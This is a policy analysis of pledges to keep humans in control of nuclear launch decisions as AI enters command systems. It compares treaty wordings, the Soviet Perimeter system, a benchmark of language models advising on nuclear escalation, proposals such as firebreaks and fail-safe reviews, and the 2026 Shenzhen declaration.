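Su and colleagues made the most direct request in October 2025. They want the five, and potentially every nuclear-armed state, to confirm the principle explicitly. For the near term, they also suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They add that the ban might have to cover every platform able to carry a nuclear weapon, because governments could otherwise evade it by calling a system conventional. They also discuss renouncing or limiting AI in certain weapon systems, citing a 2023 report from the Institute for Security and Technology, a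 California research group.

Su and colleagues want the five to make a shared affirmation but leave open which document would contain it. The experts who asked for AI to go on the official agenda of the P5 process wanted only a forum, which is a smaller request still. The three-power working paper has the plainest link of all these texts to the 2022 statement, but in it three signatories interpreted the statement without the other two.

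Officials can put AI on the agenda of the P5 process without involving their leaders, but the process publishes so little that other governments might never learn whether any of the five had made a commitment. Repeating or amending the 2022 statement would require five leaders to agree while relations among them are poor, but any government could then quote the result.

If the leaders added human control to the statement, it would fit most naturally in the clause on national measures against "unauthorized or unintended use". That is the only clause about what happens inside each state's own nuclear system, and all five have accepted it. The three powers' paper likewise puts human control directly after measures to prevent accidents and unauthorised detonations. The General Assembly also named "accidental, unintended or unauthorized use" as the danger from AI.

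Adding to this clause could also spare the five from having to define AI, because the addition could say that each state's measures include human control over nuclear use whatever technology its forces employ. That would remove half of Russia's objection about terms, but the other half, about the meaning of human control, would remain. Since the clause lets each state choose its own measures, each state would also judge its own compliance.

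### Two wordings, four cases

The value of a promise by all five would depend on its wording. The table applies the three-power wording of 2022 and the Biden-Xi wording of 2024 to four systems, assuming that every state that might own one of them had accepted both wordings.

| Case | Three powers, 2022 | Biden and Xi, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A machine launches by itself | Forbids | Forbids, unless an instruction given in advance counts as the decision |
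| Russia's Perimeter system | Unclear | Probably permits |
| AI classifies a missile warning | Permits with human involvement, but unclear how much | Permits |
| AI drafts strike options | Permits with human involvement, but unclear how much | Permits |

The pledges clearly rule out a machine that launches on its own, but an order given in advance complicates the case. If a president ordered a computer to fire when it detected a certain number of incoming warheads, a government could argue under the Biden-Xi wording that a human had made the decision, conditionally and in advance. That argument fails under the three-power wording, which also requires human control over *executing* the decision.

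Perimeter is a real example of this complication. The Soviet Union built this semi-automatic system in the 1980s so that it could retaliate even if a first strike killed its leaders, and Karakaev said in 2011 that it was still in service. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, described how it works. The leadership switches the system on in a crisis. Sensors then look for signs of nuclear explosions on home territory, while the system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If it detects explosions and the links have failed, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. If they decide to launch, command rockets take off and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

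People act at two points in that sequence, and the officers in the bunker can decline. That is probably enough to satisfy the Biden-Xi wording. Under the three-power wording, the steps in between also matter. The machine's finding that the country is under nuclear attack and its leaders are out of reach is surely "critical to informing" the officers' decision, and no human controls it. A Russian lawyer could reply that people designed the rules and switched the system on, which is a kind of involvement. The two wordings also differ in scope. Biden and Xi were speaking about AI, and Mennesson and Harjani, for instance, reserve that term for systems trained on data, not those that follow pre-programmed rules. If Perimeter still works as Yarynich described, it falls outside their definition, but the three-power sentence applies to it regardless.

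The wordings differ most on missile warnings. In 1983 Oko, the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system, falsely reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. A government could replace Petrov with software and still keep the Biden-Xi promise, provided that a leader gave the order. The three-power wording would keep a person in his job, because judging a warning directly informs the decision. But it does not specify what that person must be able to do. An officer who sees the raw sensor data and has time to doubt it is "involved", but arguably so is one who only sees a red light and presses a button to pass the warning on.

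Software that draws up strike options raises the same difficulty, though less visibly because it never controls a weapon. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that labels such as "human-in-the-loop" are poorly suited to systems that advise commanders, because these systems can shape lethal decisions without executing them. A president who picks from three options has made the decision, as Biden and Xi require, even if a program discarded a fourth that would have ended the crisis. The three-power wording calls for human involvement in drawing up the list, but a staff officer's signature might satisfy it.

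American practice suggests a permissive reading. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, said that AI was "now integral" to its mission and enabled it to analyse vast data streams. Kimball quotes the passage in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The commander did not say how much of that work informs nuclear decisions. British officials have been no more forthcoming. Su and colleagues cite a February 2025 answer to the House of Lords in which the defence ministry said only that research on the risks of AI in sensitive applications was under way.

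### Is the promise too cheap, and can anyone check it?

Such pledges are easy to dismiss because they require governments only to do what they already intend to do. Leaders guard their authority to launch nuclear weapons, and no government says it wants to hand that authority to a machine. Saltini and a co-author wrote in 2024, as quoted by Su and colleagues, that without benchmarks such commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety". The United States made a similar complaint about disarmament in general in its *Explanation of vote after the vote* (2025), saying there was no shortage of "conferences, working groups, or joint statements".

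One reply is that what states want can change. Fear of losing its leadership in a first strike led the Soviet Union to automate most of a retaliatory launch, and by some accounts its designers considered leaving out the bunker crew as well. Shorter warning times also encourage automation. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that in May 2025 his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. Pakistan is not one of the five, but any government facing such a deadline has a reason to let software make that judgment, and later perhaps handle some of the response. A pledge is easiest to obtain before any state badly wants to break it, and Scharre and Depp report that nuclear uses of AI are for now "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon.

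Russia's behaviour is also evidence that the pledge has drawbacks for a country that makes it. If it had none, Russia could have made it in 2024 and deprived the United States of a talking point. Russia may have been holding out for something in return, disliked following an American lead, or wanted to keep a military option, and any of these would mean that it saw some drawback in agreeing.

Verification is the harder problem. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether an officer or a program classified a radar signal, and the software could be changed after an inspector examined it. A declaration therefore cannot reassure a rival who suspects cheating.

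The pledge can still have some effect at home, by giving legislators and a ministry's engineers a rule to cite. Members of the US Congress introduced a bill in 2023 to bar the use of government money "to launch a nuclear weapon using an autonomous weapons system", which would have turned part of the pledge into domestic law. This helps much less in Russia or China, where no legislature can compel the government to act.

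Defenders of the pledge can also argue that verification matters little when nobody gains by cheating, since a state that secretly let a machine start a nuclear war would endanger itself first. This is persuasive for the Biden-Xi wording, but only because hardly anyone wants to do what it forbids, which is also why states give up little by agreeing to it. The three-power wording extends to warning and planning, where armed forces do want AI and would gain from using more of it than they admit. Holding all five powers to that promise would achieve more, but it is also the promise that a suspicious rival would have most reason to want to inspect.

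## Proposals for working rules on AI, and the Shenzhen summit of 2026

### Why human control may not be enough

The promise of human control spread further in May 2026, when Russia wrote in its national report to the Review Conference that it gives people "a decisive role" in nuclear matters and called this approach "an immutable constant". Kimball quotes the passage in the notes to his July speech in Italy, which the Arms Control Association published. Russia's wording goes well beyond its missile commander's remark in 2024 that replacing a human was "currently impractical". But at the same conference Russia alone opposed language on AI in nuclear command, so it seems readier to describe its own practice than to join a shared text. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea,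 as having made some promise of this kind.

As more governments accepted the principle, specialists turned to what it leaves out. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the principle "necessary" but "insufficient". Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, made a similar case in Washington on 11 September. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) says the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" and speeding up their decisions, even if no machine has authority over the weapons.

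One way this could happen is through automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment. Kimball thinks leaders under stress are especially prone to it, and notes that AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. He also fears that software will omit the more imaginative responses from the options it gives a leader.

If AI lets one side's forces act faster, the other side has less time to judge what they are doing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) asks what meaningful control would amount to if people had to rely on AI just to keep up. But software could also give people more time to assess a warning. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) describes a program that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force to filter out false missile tracks by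 their speed, shape and altitude. Other software could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or recognise that a sensor was faulty. Fewer false alarms would improve safety, but leaders would gain time only if the armed forces used the faster analysis to allow more thought rather than to respond sooner.

AI-aided conventional weapons could start a nuclear war without affecting nuclear command. Kimball warns that autonomous weapons might attack nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke retaliation, and says India carried out such an attack on Pakistan in 2025. Perry World House, describing the same conflict, refers only to airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. The nature of a target may be disputed, and in a crisis the government under attack would have to decide quickly what the attacker had been aiming at. AI could also help a state track its rival's submarines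 and mobile launchers. The rival might then doubt that its forces would survive a first strike and be tempted to use them early. A pledge about the decision to launch would not remove these risks, because humans on both sides could keep full control of that decision and still go to war.

### How language models answer nuclear questions

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, provide some evidence on what AI advice might look like. They tested large language models, the software behind chatbots, on 151 scenarios written by two specialists in international relations. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model had to advise a nuclear-armed state by picking one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers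 varied the state, and in some versions they added sentences saying that its survival was at stake and raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. They gave every prompt to eight American and Chinese models five times, shuffling the options each time, and collected about 380,000 answers across all 151 scenarios.

Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its escalation answers, but nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. The combined share averaged 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because some states do threaten nuclear use earlier than others.

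The inconsistency of the answers is more worrying for command and control. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once could not know that asking again might have reversed the recommendation.

These results do not show how a real command system would behave. The models answered a multiple-choice question in one exchange and could not ask for more information, consult an ally or send a private signal. When the researchers reran a small sample with "None of the above" as an added option, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. The researchers had no human answers for comparison, and officers might have been just as inconsistent. A military system would have its own instructions, data and tools, and software that sorts radar tracks need not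 be a language model. The argument about automation bias depends on whether a person would follow the advice, which the experiment did not test.

### Who would promise what

The 2026 proposals address these problems to different degrees. Kimball's are the most detailed. His association is developing further options with a laboratory at Berkeley and a European partner, according to the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* project page. He uses "firebreaks" to mean automatic barriers in command systems that block any step towards nuclear use unless a human approves it.

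The broadest proposal, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), calls for a treaty. It came from a July meeting outside Rome of more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, nuclear researchers and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Clarke, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, 2026).

Other proposals began with the United States and China. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and security since 2019. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua draws on the dialogue in a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* In May, CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, urged Trump to discuss the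 subject with Xi.

| Proposal | Who would commit | To what | How others could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimball | The major nuclear-armed states, through coordinated action or a binding agreement | Human control over nuclear use, firebreaks, an end to postures of prompt retaliation | Regular reports to a standing group of government experts, independent audits |
| Rome appeal | States joining a treaty, with further steps by all nuclear-armed states | No "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, fail-safe reviews, longer decision time | No method given for the AI treaty |
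| Nuclear Threat Initiative | Each nuclear-armed state separately | Periodic fail-safe reviews that cover AI | A state could announce a review but would probably keep the findings secret |
| Sun | The United States and China, then Britain, France and Russia | Human control, then agreed red lines for particular uses of AI | Very little at first, since Sun expects transparency to remain difficult |
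| CNAS | The United States and China | Renewed commitment to human control, working-level talks on AI in nuclear operations | Whether the talks take place |

Kimball's firebreaks would prevent different things. He wants early-warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority. That would stop a machine from launching, but a president could still believe a false warning and order a launch. A physical disconnection might be easier to inspect than software because an inspector can look at a cable, though the inspector would need access to one of the most secret buildings in the country. His proposed ban on using AI-assisted software to select nuclear targets would do more to keep a machine from narrowing the options.

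Giving up prompt retaliation would do the most to give leaders time to decide, whatever software a state used. It is also the hardest of these steps for a government that fears losing its missiles or its leaders in a first strike. The measures that governments could accept most easily guard against a launch by machine, which few governments want anyway. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate a launch to a machine, but that AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war.

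The Rome treaty would depend heavily on the meaning of "reckless", which the appeal does not define, so a government could sign and then describe its own use of AI as careful. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, whom Clarke quotes, called the appeal "a useful starting point" whose value depends on governments turning its principles into rules. Sun considers a complete ban unrealistic, though it would be clearer, and wants both countries to weigh the benefits of AI too. He suggests breaking nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into individual steps and identifying the risks at each. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* also defends a restricted role for AI.

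Of these proposals, fail-safe reviews depend least on relations between rivals, because each state checks its own nuclear systems for ways that error, intrusion or faulty technology could lead to unintended use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the reviews to be independent and to question old assumptions, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. It also warns that the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. Reviewers would need both kinds of knowledge and a common method. For the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes that several Pentagon offices, Strategic Command and the nuclear weapons agency write that method together.

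A rival could benefit from a secret review even though it would learn little from it. If Russian engineers find and fix a fault that might have produced a false alarm, Americans are safer whether or not they hear about it. A secret cut in warheads would not offer the same reassurance. A government could, however, claim credit for a thorough review after holding a superficial one, or none.

These reviews are also the most closely linked to the 2022 statement, because they would be one way to carry out the clause in which each of the five intends to strengthen its measures against "unauthorized or unintended use". Sun's plan would reach the same five governments but builds on the Biden-Xi agreement of 2024. Kimball's editorial and the Rome appeal do not mention the statement. CNAS bypasses the five as a group, and Shanahan also looked to Trump and Xi to turn the principle into concrete measures.

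### Secrecy, speed and flexibility

Perry World House argued in November that governments may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear forces than on the size of arsenals. It doubts that Cold War arms control, designed for two superpowers, can work for three nuclear peers. Concern about AI, by contrast, has brought governments together outside the usual arms-control talks and already produced modest results. The institute wants to build on this progress, paying particular attention to what Beijing might accept.

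It considers the usual objections real but often overstated. One objection is that AI changes too fast for any agreement. It argues that an agreement would stay relevant for years because what matters is how fast armed forces can absorb the technology, and they do so slowly. This is probably right for systems that must pass long military testing, but it is less reassuring given that the head of US Strategic Command already calls AI "integral" to the command's mission.

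The institute points out that commercial AI comes with standards and testing practices that are already partly public. Negotiators could refer to these without exposing classified programmes. That would give them specific terms to write into a commitment, but an outsider still could not tell whether a particular warning system had passed the tests.

Governments also want to stay flexible while they find out what AI can do for them. Adopting AI slowly does not remove that motive and may prolong it. There may also be a military reason to keep automation available. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A threat is easier to believe if the leader who makes it cannot easily call it off. A government that relies on nuclear threats, as Russia has since 2022, might therefore see a disadvantage in giving up the option.

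### The Shenzhen declaration

Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies. The day before, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) had listed the results that would count as productive:

- a commitment by all three countries to meaningful human control over nuclear use, with senior channels for discussing AI and nuclear risk;
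- a commitment to fail-safe reviews;
- better crisis communications between the United States and China;
- the start of US-Chinese talks on giving notice of missile tests;
- a commitment to separate US-Russian and US-Chinese dialogues on strategic stability.

It advised readers to keep their expectations modest.

The leaders talked for about 90 minutes, according to *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026). The full text of their declaration, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points and does not mention AI. Three deal with UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised that their countries "will conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

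That promise is the only item on the list that the summit even partly delivered. "Will conduct" is firmer than the 2022 statement, in which the five leaders were only resolved to pursue dialogue. But Croucher notes that the new dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would keep coordinating at working level. Putin told journalists that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Kimball welcomed the central sentence but wanted "much more than rhetoric".

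The three leaders also left out most of the text around that sentence in the 2022 statement, including the passages on complying with arms-control agreements, negotiating disarmament and targeting. They dropped the clause on unauthorised and unintended use as well, so the Shenzhen text has no passage about each state's own nuclear systems where a promise about AI could naturally fit.

The declaration did not mention AI, even in a general sentence on human control. The absence of France and the United Kingdom does not explain the omission, since both had pledged human control in 2022. The United States had repeated its pledge in its report to the 2026 Review Conference, Russia had given its assurance there, and China had accepted the principle with Biden. A general sentence would therefore have committed none of the three to much more than it had already said. They may have run out of time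 or interest, or Russia may again have resisted a common text.

### What Trump and Xi reportedly agreed

Trump and Xi also held a bilateral meeting in Shenzhen, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further on CNBC the next day, as reported in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made by "SI" (short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI), and that it should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He restated this as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

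The declaration that Trump and Xi had issued with Putin does not record their agreement on military AI. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

If Bessent reported it accurately, the understanding is broader than the one Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which concerned only "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Any nuclear strike is surely a major military action, and so is a large conventional attack on missile silos or command centres. The understanding could therefore cover one of the dangers that the nuclear pledges do not.

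Bessent's wording is also weaker. Biden and Xi wanted humans to control the decision, whereas Bessent spoke of humans being involved in decisions that a machine makes, which can mean very little. The word "major" leaves another gap, because a small automated strike on a single radar could blind part of an early-warning system, and the state that launched it would decide whether it was major. Bessent's last version applies to the moment of launch, so software could still assess the warning and draft the options beforehand.
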